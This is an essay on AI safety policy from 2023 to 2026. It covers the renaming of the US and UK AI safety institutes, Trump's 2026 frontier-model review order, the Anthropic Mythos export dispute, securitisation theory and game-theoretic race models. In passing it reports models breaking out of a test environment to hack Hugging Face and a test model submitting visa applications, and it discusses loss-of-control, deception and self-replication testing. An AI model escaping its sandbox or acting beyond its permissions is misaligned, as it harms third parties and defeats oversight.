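Some of the people most worried about catastrophic risk also opposed signing the Paris declaration. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious, CSIS reported. Its co-founder, Max Tegmark, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" for international collaboration, as quoted by the Deccan Herald. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on the company's website. He was concerned about safety, but he also wanted governments to prepare for what very powerful AI might do to the labour market.

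Tasioulas and colleagues at Oxford took nearly the opposite view. They regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach, but welcomed the declaration's move away from talk of existential threats. Support for the declaration could therefore conflict with concern about catastrophe.

Refusing to sign in Paris is probably weak evidence that a government will not cooperate against catastrophic risk, because there is little reason to think unwilling governments were much more likely to refuse than willing ones. A government that feared catastrophe above all could have refused, as the Future of Life Institute advised, and one that gave the danger no thought could have signed without giving anything up. Britain's stated reason, if sincere, would put it closer to the government that feared catastrophe.

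The refusals are better evidence of a political division among culturally close countries than of a cultural one, since the other main English-speaking governments all signed. The United States and Britain also gave, or reportedly had, different reasons for refusing.

Vance's speech is better evidence of the American attitude to catastrophic risk than the missing signature, because he explicitly ranked safety below opportunity. But he did not deny the danger, and he left open what his government would do if a danger from AI seemed more urgent than losing ground to China.

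## How "safety" became "security" in Washington and London

When Vance spoke in Paris, his government had been in office for three weeks and had already revoked the main American policy on catastrophic AI risk. A new government can change a national position this quickly because it can cancel its predecessor's orders without the legislature's approval. It also appoints people with different aims, who review what officials did under the old orders. Renaming public bodies and rewriting their tasks takes longer because someone has to decide what to keep. The new ministers answer to a different coalition of voters and companies, whose complaints about the old policy suggest what to cut first.

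### The American reversal

President Biden had set the old policy two days before the Bletchley summit, in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). He used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered large models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

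Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour, including any tests of whether a model could copy itself. Until officials set other conditions, these requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if developers had trained it mainly on biological sequences. The constraint was weak, since a company could still release a model after filing its reports, but it was compulsory, unlike anything in the summit declarations.

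In the same order, Biden also wrote that his administration would not tolerate AI that worsened discrimination in hiring, housing or healthcare, and he promised workers a say in how employers use AI. Someone who disliked his views on equality or labour unions could therefore oppose the order for reasons unrelated to biological weapons.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), including others on COVID-19 vaccination and sanctions in the West Bank. He justified the whole list by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". He gave no reason specific to AI and cited no new assessment of the technology or of China, which is strong evidence that the change of party was the immediate cause. The Defense Production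 Act remained law, but the revocation ended the instruction to use it on AI companies.

The change of personnel also began that day, when Trump cancelled Biden's list, less than three weeks old, of officials who could act as director of the White House science office. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) put Trump's science adviser, his national security adviser and a Special Advisor for AI and Crypto in charge of AI policy. They had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might obstruct the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The only fault in AI systems that Trump's order mentioned was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

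Trump later gave a different reason for the revocation. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House order from December, he described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". This may have been his reason all along, since the original order made 78 cancellations and its preamble had little room to explain each one. But he first presented the revocation as part of a general break with Biden, and only later as help for the AI industry.

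### A new name for the American institute

The AI Safety Institute took longer to change. Biden's administration had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center has since changed its name again.

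He nevertheless gave the centre tasks that were largely about national security. Its staff would make voluntary testing agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They would also look for backdoors, or hidden means of access and manipulation, in foreign adversaries' AI systems. The list does not include loss of control, perhaps partly because that risk is harder to demonstrate. A tester can more easily show that a model gives useful advice about a pathogen than that a future model would escape its developers.

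The centre's foreign role changed more than its testing. In May 2024, as the Seoul summit opened, the U.S. Department of Commerce had announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes. Lutnick wanted CAISI to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The coalition around the policy also changed. Biden had told agencies to consider the views of industry, academics, civil society, labour unions and allies, whereas Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government.

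Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. The centre's list of tasks suggests continuity in biological and cyber testing, but supports Carvao's view on loss of control and the centre's intended role abroad.

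### The Action Plan

Trump's advisers published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, six months after he had asked for it. The introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance", but the full text (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) takes catastrophic risk more seriously than this opening suggests. The plan acknowledges that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, and recommends that CAISI work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The legal researcher Bullock (2025) singled out this section for praise in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

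The 2025 plan went further than Biden on one biological risk. Biden had told agencies that fund life-science research to make recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow screening rules, and had suggested that suppliers could show compliance through their own attestation. The plan recommended that the government enforce the requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This suggests that the new administration still worried about at least some catastrophic risks.

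Concern about loss of control also returned in a different form. The drafters conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and they proposed a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and AI control. They wanted this research because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, whereas Biden had treated a model that evades human control as a danger in itself.

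The plan's drafters instead wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. That part of the instruction therefore has little practical effect at NIST, but it signals to supporters that the government is on their side.

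This concern with speech is deeply American, but it does not explain the difference between Biden's and Trump's policies in cultural terms, because both sides appealed to the same tradition. Biden warned in his order that AI could have a chilling effect on First Amendment rights by making it easier to collect and use personal information. Trump's advisers cited free speech in opposing AI systems that promote social agendas.

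### The British renaming

Britain's Conservative government gave its institute a broad remit in November 2023. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers set four priorities for early tests:

1. capabilities that criminals, terrorists or hostile states could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical science
2. effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy
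3. the strength of the safeguards around a model
4. loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or replicate on its own

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

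These statements conflict if the institute had been working on all four of its priorities, because one of them plainly included bias. They are easier to reconcile if bias had become a small part of its work in practice. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, who had led it since 2023, said it had focused on security from the start. He had an interest in presenting the change as continuity, but older documents partly support him. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, officials had already chosen misuse and loss of control as the main subjects.

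Loss of control is missing from the Munich announcement, but Kyle brought it back ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He also explained that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, so the government had moved this work rather than abandoned it.

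| Subject | United States, 2023 | United States, 2025 | Britain, 2023 | Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Compulsory reports from companies; screening of DNA orders | Voluntary tests; a proposal to enforce DNA screening | Priority for tests | Continued |
| Cyberattack | Compulsory reports from companies | Voluntary tests | Priority for tests | Continued |
| Loss of control | Part of the definition of a dangerous model; reports on tests for self-replication | Not among CAISI's tasks; research on control in the Action Plan | Priority for tests | Not in the announcement; restored in Kyle's letter |
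| Bias and discrimination | Civil rights as a guiding principle | Proposal to remove references to diversity and inclusion from NIST's framework | Priority for tests | Left to other programmes |

Both governments kept testing for biological and cyber risk and cut back work on bias. The important loss in the United States was mandatory requirements on AI companies. Britain had none to lose because its institute had never been a regulator. Kyle treated bias as another team's job, while Trump's advisers regarded much of the earlier work on it as a political project that the government should undo.

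### What happens when a danger becomes a security matter

In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed a theory of *securitisation*, the process by which leaders turn an issue into a security matter. They argued that a leader who calls something a security threat changes the situation as well as describing it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with making a promise or naming a ship.

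In a later definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes from Buzan and Wæver, a political community comes to regard something as an existential threat to an object it values, such as the nation, and this makes it possible to call for "urgent and exceptional measures". The leader's words are not enough, because an audience such as the public or the legislature has to accept the threat and tolerate the response, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains in applying the theory to AI.

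Suppose a government learns that an AI model can help people make a dangerous virus. If ministers treat this as a problem of laboratory safety, university scientists can study it, publish their results and invite colleagues from Beijing. If ministers treat the same danger as a matter of national security, defence laboratories may take over, and officials may classify the results and see the colleagues from Beijing as a security risk.

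By the strict definition, neither Britain nor the United States securitised AI in 2025, because neither took exceptional measures against it. Testing agreements in both countries remained voluntary, and Lutnick objected to officials who used national security as a reason to regulate. The change of language mainly affected who would do the work. Kyle's institute would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and CAISI with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, feared that this would go further. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) argued that Britain was turning toward using frontier AI in defence, which brings risks of its own.

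The new language helped people worried about catastrophe, because by 2025 many Republicans associated "AI safety" with regulation, censorship and diversity programmes. Officials could defend tests for biological weapons to them even when they could not defend an AI safety institute, and the Action Plan recommends such tests. The new administration might well have cut this work if it had still depended on the language of safety.

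The disadvantage of the language of security is that it can narrow cooperation to allies. In 2023 the British government promised that its institute would "make its work available to the world", although it would share test results with other countries only where it could do so safely. A ministerial statement of February 2025 promised to share research "with our allies" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This small change of wording does not prove that the institute stopped sharing anything, but it is the change the theory would predict.

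The American texts show a larger shift. Biden pledged to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". The Action Plan favored working with "like-minded nations", offered American technology to countries that would join "America's AI alliance", and called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. CAISI would test Chinese models as a possible threat. It is hard to tell how much of this shift came from the language of security, since the Action Plan also describes a race, which would discourage cooperation with China whatever the danger was called. The British wording is cleaner evidence because Kyle's announcement did not mention a race.

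Buzan and Wæver (2009) argue in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* that security so often divides countries because states can easily present one another as threats, while it is hard to convince an audience that humanity as a whole is threatened. This may be why loss of control fared worse than misuse as a policy concern in 2025. A terrorist with a pathogen and a Chinese model with a backdoor both involve an enemy, whereas an AI system that escapes its developers' control does not. Such a system could also harm people in every country, so there is less reason to exclude rivals from efforts to prevent it.

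In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) goes further, arguing that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. Sears proposes a security policy that protects humankind instead of the nation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends ordinary risk management as a better basis for lasting cooperation. Both proposals are sensible, but neither solves the problem American officials faced in 2025 of describing the work in a way their own coalition would support.

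Treating AI as a security matter makes allies the obvious first partners, but a government can still decide that it needs to talk to its adversary. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons because each saw the other as a mortal threat, and in September 2026 Washington agreed to open a channel on AI with Beijing.

The theory also allows for some slower causes. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) argues that leaders in the United States, the European Union and China all present AI as a security matter, but that each system's institutions determine how it responds. In China, officials tend to treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with broad state control. Such institutional habits could explain lasting differences between countries, but they could not explain two changes of language within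 five months.

### Did London follow Washington?

Britain's new government took office in July 2024 and renamed the country's institute seven months later, less than four weeks after Trump took office and three days after Vance's speech. These dates are weaker evidence than they seem that Britain followed its ally, because seven months is not a long time for a new government to reorganise a public body. Trump's administration, which was in much more of a hurry, took over four months to rename its own institute.

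Britain also renamed its institute first. Lutnick did not announce CAISI until June, so Kyle cannot have copied him. At most he was responding to the new administration's general attitude, which had been clear since January. The Americans did not put "security" in the new name, although in June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had legislative text for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

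Several parts of the British change had domestic origins. In its statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government linked the new name to its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth, and to its promise to protect national security. Work with the Home Office on child abuse images followed a domestic plan to outlaw AI tools made to produce them. The new team for this work probably took more than three days to arrange, so Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the reorganisation, though it could have influenced how Kyle presented it.

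The disclaimer about "bias or freedom of speech" is the best evidence of American influence. Freedom of speech was not among the institute's four priorities in 2023, so British officials had little reason to announce that it would not be a focus, but Vance had just raised both bias and censorship in Paris. Kyle's explanation was that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. That may be true, but he cited no evidence.

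As with the refusal in Paris, party ideology would predict the opposite of what happened, since the Conservatives had included bias and discrimination in the institute's remit and Labour removed them. Labour's hopes for the AI industry explain the change better. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services, and said he wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

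Britain did not play down loss of control when the Americans did, which suggests that it was not simply following Washington. Kyle raised the danger in his letter a month after Trump had revoked Biden's order, and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from". The British government's domestic plans seem to explain most of what the institute would do, while the alliance with Washington better explains the disclaimer and perhaps the choice of date. Both explanations are political, but the division between them is a judgement based on timing and wording, because the official documents do not mention Washington's influence.

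## Why the same US government changed its position in 2026

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. On 2 June 2026, he signed his own, which asked AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The same party was in office both times, so national positions do not simply follow the party in power.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasised continuity, since the government already relied mainly on voluntary tests and partnerships with industry. The Action Plan of July 2025 had also recommended testing frontier models for security risks, but the executive order went further by setting deadlines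 and giving the intelligence agencies a role.

### What the June order asks for

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a review in three steps:

1. Federal agencies design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
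2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can repair weaknesses in their software before attackers find them.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait longer.

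Only cyber abilities count toward the threshold. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that could deceive its operators, would not be reviewed if it were poor at hacking. Biden's order had covered all three dangers, and its threshold was public, not secret. But Biden had required only reports and test results, while Trump wanted access to the models.

The order gives officials no power to make developers take part in the review. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days was too short. On the day of the signing, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

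Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

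Representatives of more than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. It was unclear afterwards whether the text was finished, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials told the companies that the review would for now exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is an odd gap in a policy against hacking, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

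### Mythos and the cancelled signing

The most important event before the June order was Anthropic's unveiling of its Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release to the public and gave it only to a small group of partners. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), warns of models that find unknown vulnerabilities in software, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex attacks with little human help.

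Governments had heard warnings about AI and cyberattacks since the Bletchley summit. Mythos made these warnings easier to act on, since officials could test a model's hacking ability directly and had vulnerable networks of their own to protect. According to Cameron, Mythos partly inspired a draft order that Trump was due to sign in May.

The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office for that signing, then abruptly cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a night of pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Some officials had compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over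 China.

The order the president signed in June was nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, as Pompilio noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the lead agencies must now also consult the commerce secretary. The executives who objected in May got a shorter review and a delay of less than two weeks, but they did not win the ban on mandatory licensing, which was already in the May draft.

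### The dispute with Anthropic

Ten days after the signing, the government used compulsory powers anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and a more limited version called Fable 5, which the company had released widely that week. Anthropic took both offline and said it disagreed with how the government had handled the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

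Cyber Security News (2026) traces the order to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers, who feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. Lutnick wrote in the withdrawal letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or, in effect, to let foreigners inside the United States use them.

For 18 days, a licence requirement had applied to two frontier models, although Trump had just signed an order that disclaimed any intention of creating one. The two acts are legally compatible because the disclaimer covered only one section of the order, and Commerce relied on export controls, a separate power that it already had. But a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review now knew that the government could also use export controls to require a licence. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's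 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the result was a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

Anthropic had other disputes with the administration. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a rare step that marks a supplier as a possible danger to military systems, and that the administration stalled the release of Mythos. The government caused only part of that delay, since Anthropic had decided to withhold the first version from the public before the Commerce Department intervened.

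Critics thought the administration was targeting a company it disfavoured. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". He did not want "politically unfavored actors" to have to withdraw their products on a Friday afternoon to satisfy particular officials. Five Democratic senators later questioned the basis for the restrictions and asked what standards the White House used to assess models.

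The government also targeted OpenAI, which in late June limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC reporting reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases, but this is hard to reconcile with Yicai's report that officials had to clear each organisation that wanted GPT-5.6.

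### A "hoax", a "globalist scheme" and an accord

Evidence of danger accumulated over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic and Google also disclosed safety incidents. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down.

Trump responded on social media by calling the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and saying that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. In the same post he boasted of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei. He denied the danger but threatened to use the kind of power that people worried about it wanted him to use, though for a different purpose.

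On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He described critics of AI as "the very same people" who had predicted mass death from global warming (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The comparison lets supporters judge warnings about AI by who makes them rather than by evidence about the technology. It also recalls a dispute over international authority, because Trump has twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Yet he also said of AI in the speech that "we have to be careful".

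A week later the White House announced a new executive order on what Trump now called "super intelligence", along with an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Vance presented the approach as working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" (alignment means roughly whether a model does what its developers intend), to prevent the models from hacking, and to submit to independent audits and review by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no enforcement mechanism, and he still opposed legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

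The June order left out loss of control, but a later White House agreement covered it. The president called the existential threat a hoax in the same month as that agreement.

The administration has continued in this direction since September. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications prompted the first action of Trump's new AI task force. By mid-October the task force was telling developers to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force's 120-day mandate began on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so its work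 should end in mid-February 2027.

In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines for their pledges. By the end of the month, each should form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

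### Four explanations

This record has several possible explanations. Officials may have responded to new evidence of danger, rival factions may have taken turns winning, or the administration may have been punishing its opponents. It may also have always accepted national security review while rejecting international authority.

| What happened in 2026 | New evidence | Factions | Punishment | Stable distinction |
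|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump cancels the May signing | No | Yes | No | No |
| He signs a similar order in June | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Commerce restricts Anthropic's models | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Trump calls the existential threat a hoax | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| He rejects a "globalist scheme" at the UN | No | No | No | Yes |
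| Six companies, including Anthropic, join an accord | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

**New evidence of danger** best explains the timing and subject of the June order. Mythos showed that a model could be dangerously good at hacking, and within two months Trump had signed an order about such models. The order did not cover biological weapons, although the Action Plan had treated them as a serious concern a year earlier. Similarly, "model control" was added to the task force's programme after models had escaped from tests.

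But new evidence of models' capabilities can also make a government want to use them. Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. A government would want to review such models before release whether it feared them or wanted them for its own cyber operations, so the order can't show which motive mattered more.

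Evidence also does not explain the change in Trump's language. He had more reason to worry in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, than in June, but he became more dismissive. The review period shrank by two thirds in late May, although the danger had not fallen by that much.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a divided administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael feared that it would slow development or reduce competition. This division fits the cancelled signing and the shorter review well. It could also explain why the same government both dismissed the danger and organised audits to guard against it.

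Factional conflict could explain nearly any outcome, since someone in the White House probably wanted whatever the president does. It also doesn't explain why supporters of review succeeded in 2026 and not in 2025. They needed a reason that would persuade a president who disliked regulation, and they found one in Mythos. Factional conflict therefore better explains how much oversight emerged after the new evidence than why the subject came up.

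One explanation is that the government was punishing its opponents. The supply-chain designation, the sudden order of 12 June and Trump's threat to Amodei all support this explanation, but it explains little else. The June order applied to every developer, and its draft predated the dispute over Fable. The government restricted OpenAI's launch within weeks and lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days. Curi reports that Google's top model has also gone through review. Some of the complaints about Anthropic's models came from Amazon, one of its main investors, which had little to gain from harming the company.

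Hostility could still have affected how harshly officials acted on a real concern. Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using, whereas OpenAI only had to narrow a launch. That difference may reflect dislike of Anthropic, or just timing, since Fable was already on the market when the government objected. Outsiders have no good way to tell until the government publishes its standards, which is a practical reason to publish them.

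On one reading, Trump did not reverse himself in September, because his administration already distinguished national security testing from global governance. His advisers had recommended national security tests in 2025, and Kratsios had rejected global governance in New Delhi four months before the June order. The UN speech against a "globalist scheme" and the accord with American companies a week later would both continue that policy. The talks with China that the administration accepted that month also fit, because they give nobody authority over American developers.

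The distinction between national and international oversight was already in place in 2025, so it cannot explain why pre-release review began in 2026. It also doesn't match what Trump has accepted and rejected. The draft he refused to sign in May was purely national, and he opposes binding laws from Congress as well as binding rules from abroad. He has accepted oversight that the White House can apply case by case and drop when it likes, such as a secret threshold, a licence requirement that lasts 18 days or a promise that binds only morally. This narrower preference for discretion fits more of the record. It need not come from an old American distrust of foreign authority, since presidents of any party tend to prefer discretion.

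The most plausible account combines three of these causes. Mythos put hacking on the president's agenda, his advisers and friends in the industry bargained over how much review to allow, and the White House chose a form of review that left it in control. Punishment explains some of what happened to Anthropic but not the change of policy.

A serious new danger changed this administration's position without an election, so positions do not simply follow administrations. The political thesis can still explain the change, because it also counts events and industrial pressure as fast causes. Nor does the change completely refute the cultural explanation. Its defenders would expect a government to adapt in familiar ways, and voluntary review by the national security agencies is a familiar American way to handle a dangerous technology.

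## How rivalry changes what a government gains by admitting the risk

Trump put the lead over China first when he cancelled the May signing. A leader can make that choice while believing that AI is dangerous, as long as falling behind seems worse. How bad falling behind would be depends on what the rival does, so two governments that fear catastrophe equally and want to win equally can take opposite positions. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how.

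### A race between identical states

Suppose two states each decide whether to race toward more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, neither gains nor loses anything. If only one races, it gains G = 10, in markets or military power, and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead, so these gains and losses cancel out.

Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses L = 100. The probability of catastrophe is p₁ if one state races and p₂ if both do. A 5 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 5, so if one state races alone and p₁ = 0.05, its expected payoff is 10 − 5 = 5 and its rival's is −10 − 5 = −15. The table gives one state's expected payoffs for three pairs of values for p₁ and p₂.

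| p₁ and p₂ | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −8 |
| 15% and 20% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 |
| 15% and 30% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −30 |

At 5 and 8 percent, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, racing brings 5 instead of 0, and if its rival races, racing too brings −8 instead of −15. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and end up with −8, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

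At 15 and 20 percent, each state prefers to do what the other does. Racing alone now brings −5, which is worse than the 0 each gets if both hold back, but holding back alone brings −25, which is worse than the −20 each gets if both race. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a rabbit if they expect the others to leave.

At 15 and 30 percent, the two states are in what game theorists call a harmony game. Each restrains itself whatever the other does, because joining a race yields −30 and staying out yields −25.

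Two comparisons determine which game the states are in:

- If its rival holds back, a state does better to hold back too when p₁L > G. The expected cost of the catastrophe it might cause then exceeds the prize.
- If its rival races, a state does better to hold back when (p₂ − p₁)L > G. Only the extra risk counts, because the rival has already created the rest, and G is now the loss from falling behind.

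When G is 10, p₁L and (p₂ − p₁)L are 5 and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 15 and 5 in the stag hunt, and 15 and 15 in harmony.

Probabilities of 5 and 20 percent produce a fourth game, chicken, in which identical states take opposite positions. Each would race against a rival that holds back, because a payoff of 5 is better than 0, but would hold back against a rival that races, because −15 is better than −20. Once one state commits to racing, the other's best choice is to hold back. Someone comparing their policies might well conclude that one nation was bold and the other cautious.

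### Which game the great powers are in

Researchers disagree about how rivalry changes what a government gains by admitting the risk, mainly because they make different assumptions about risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development of AI that can replace human thinking in most important tasks. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, and winning is worth 50 more than losing, the country's expected gain is 10. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from acceleration is below 10, and in a stag hunt if it is above 10.

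Harmony does not arise under their main assumptions, because the shared risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once one country is racing, the other has no reason to stay out. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a higher risk of catastrophe need not deter racing at all. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, each state compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. It would suffer the same catastrophe either way, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. This reasoning is sound if someone is certain to deploy. If both states might hold back, each compares racing with a world in which nobody races, and the risk of catastrophe becomes a reason not to race.

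The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is more hopeful. The race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe reaches 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, so greater fear of a Chinese victory cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It would, however, make an American government quicker to race if it suspected that China was racing.

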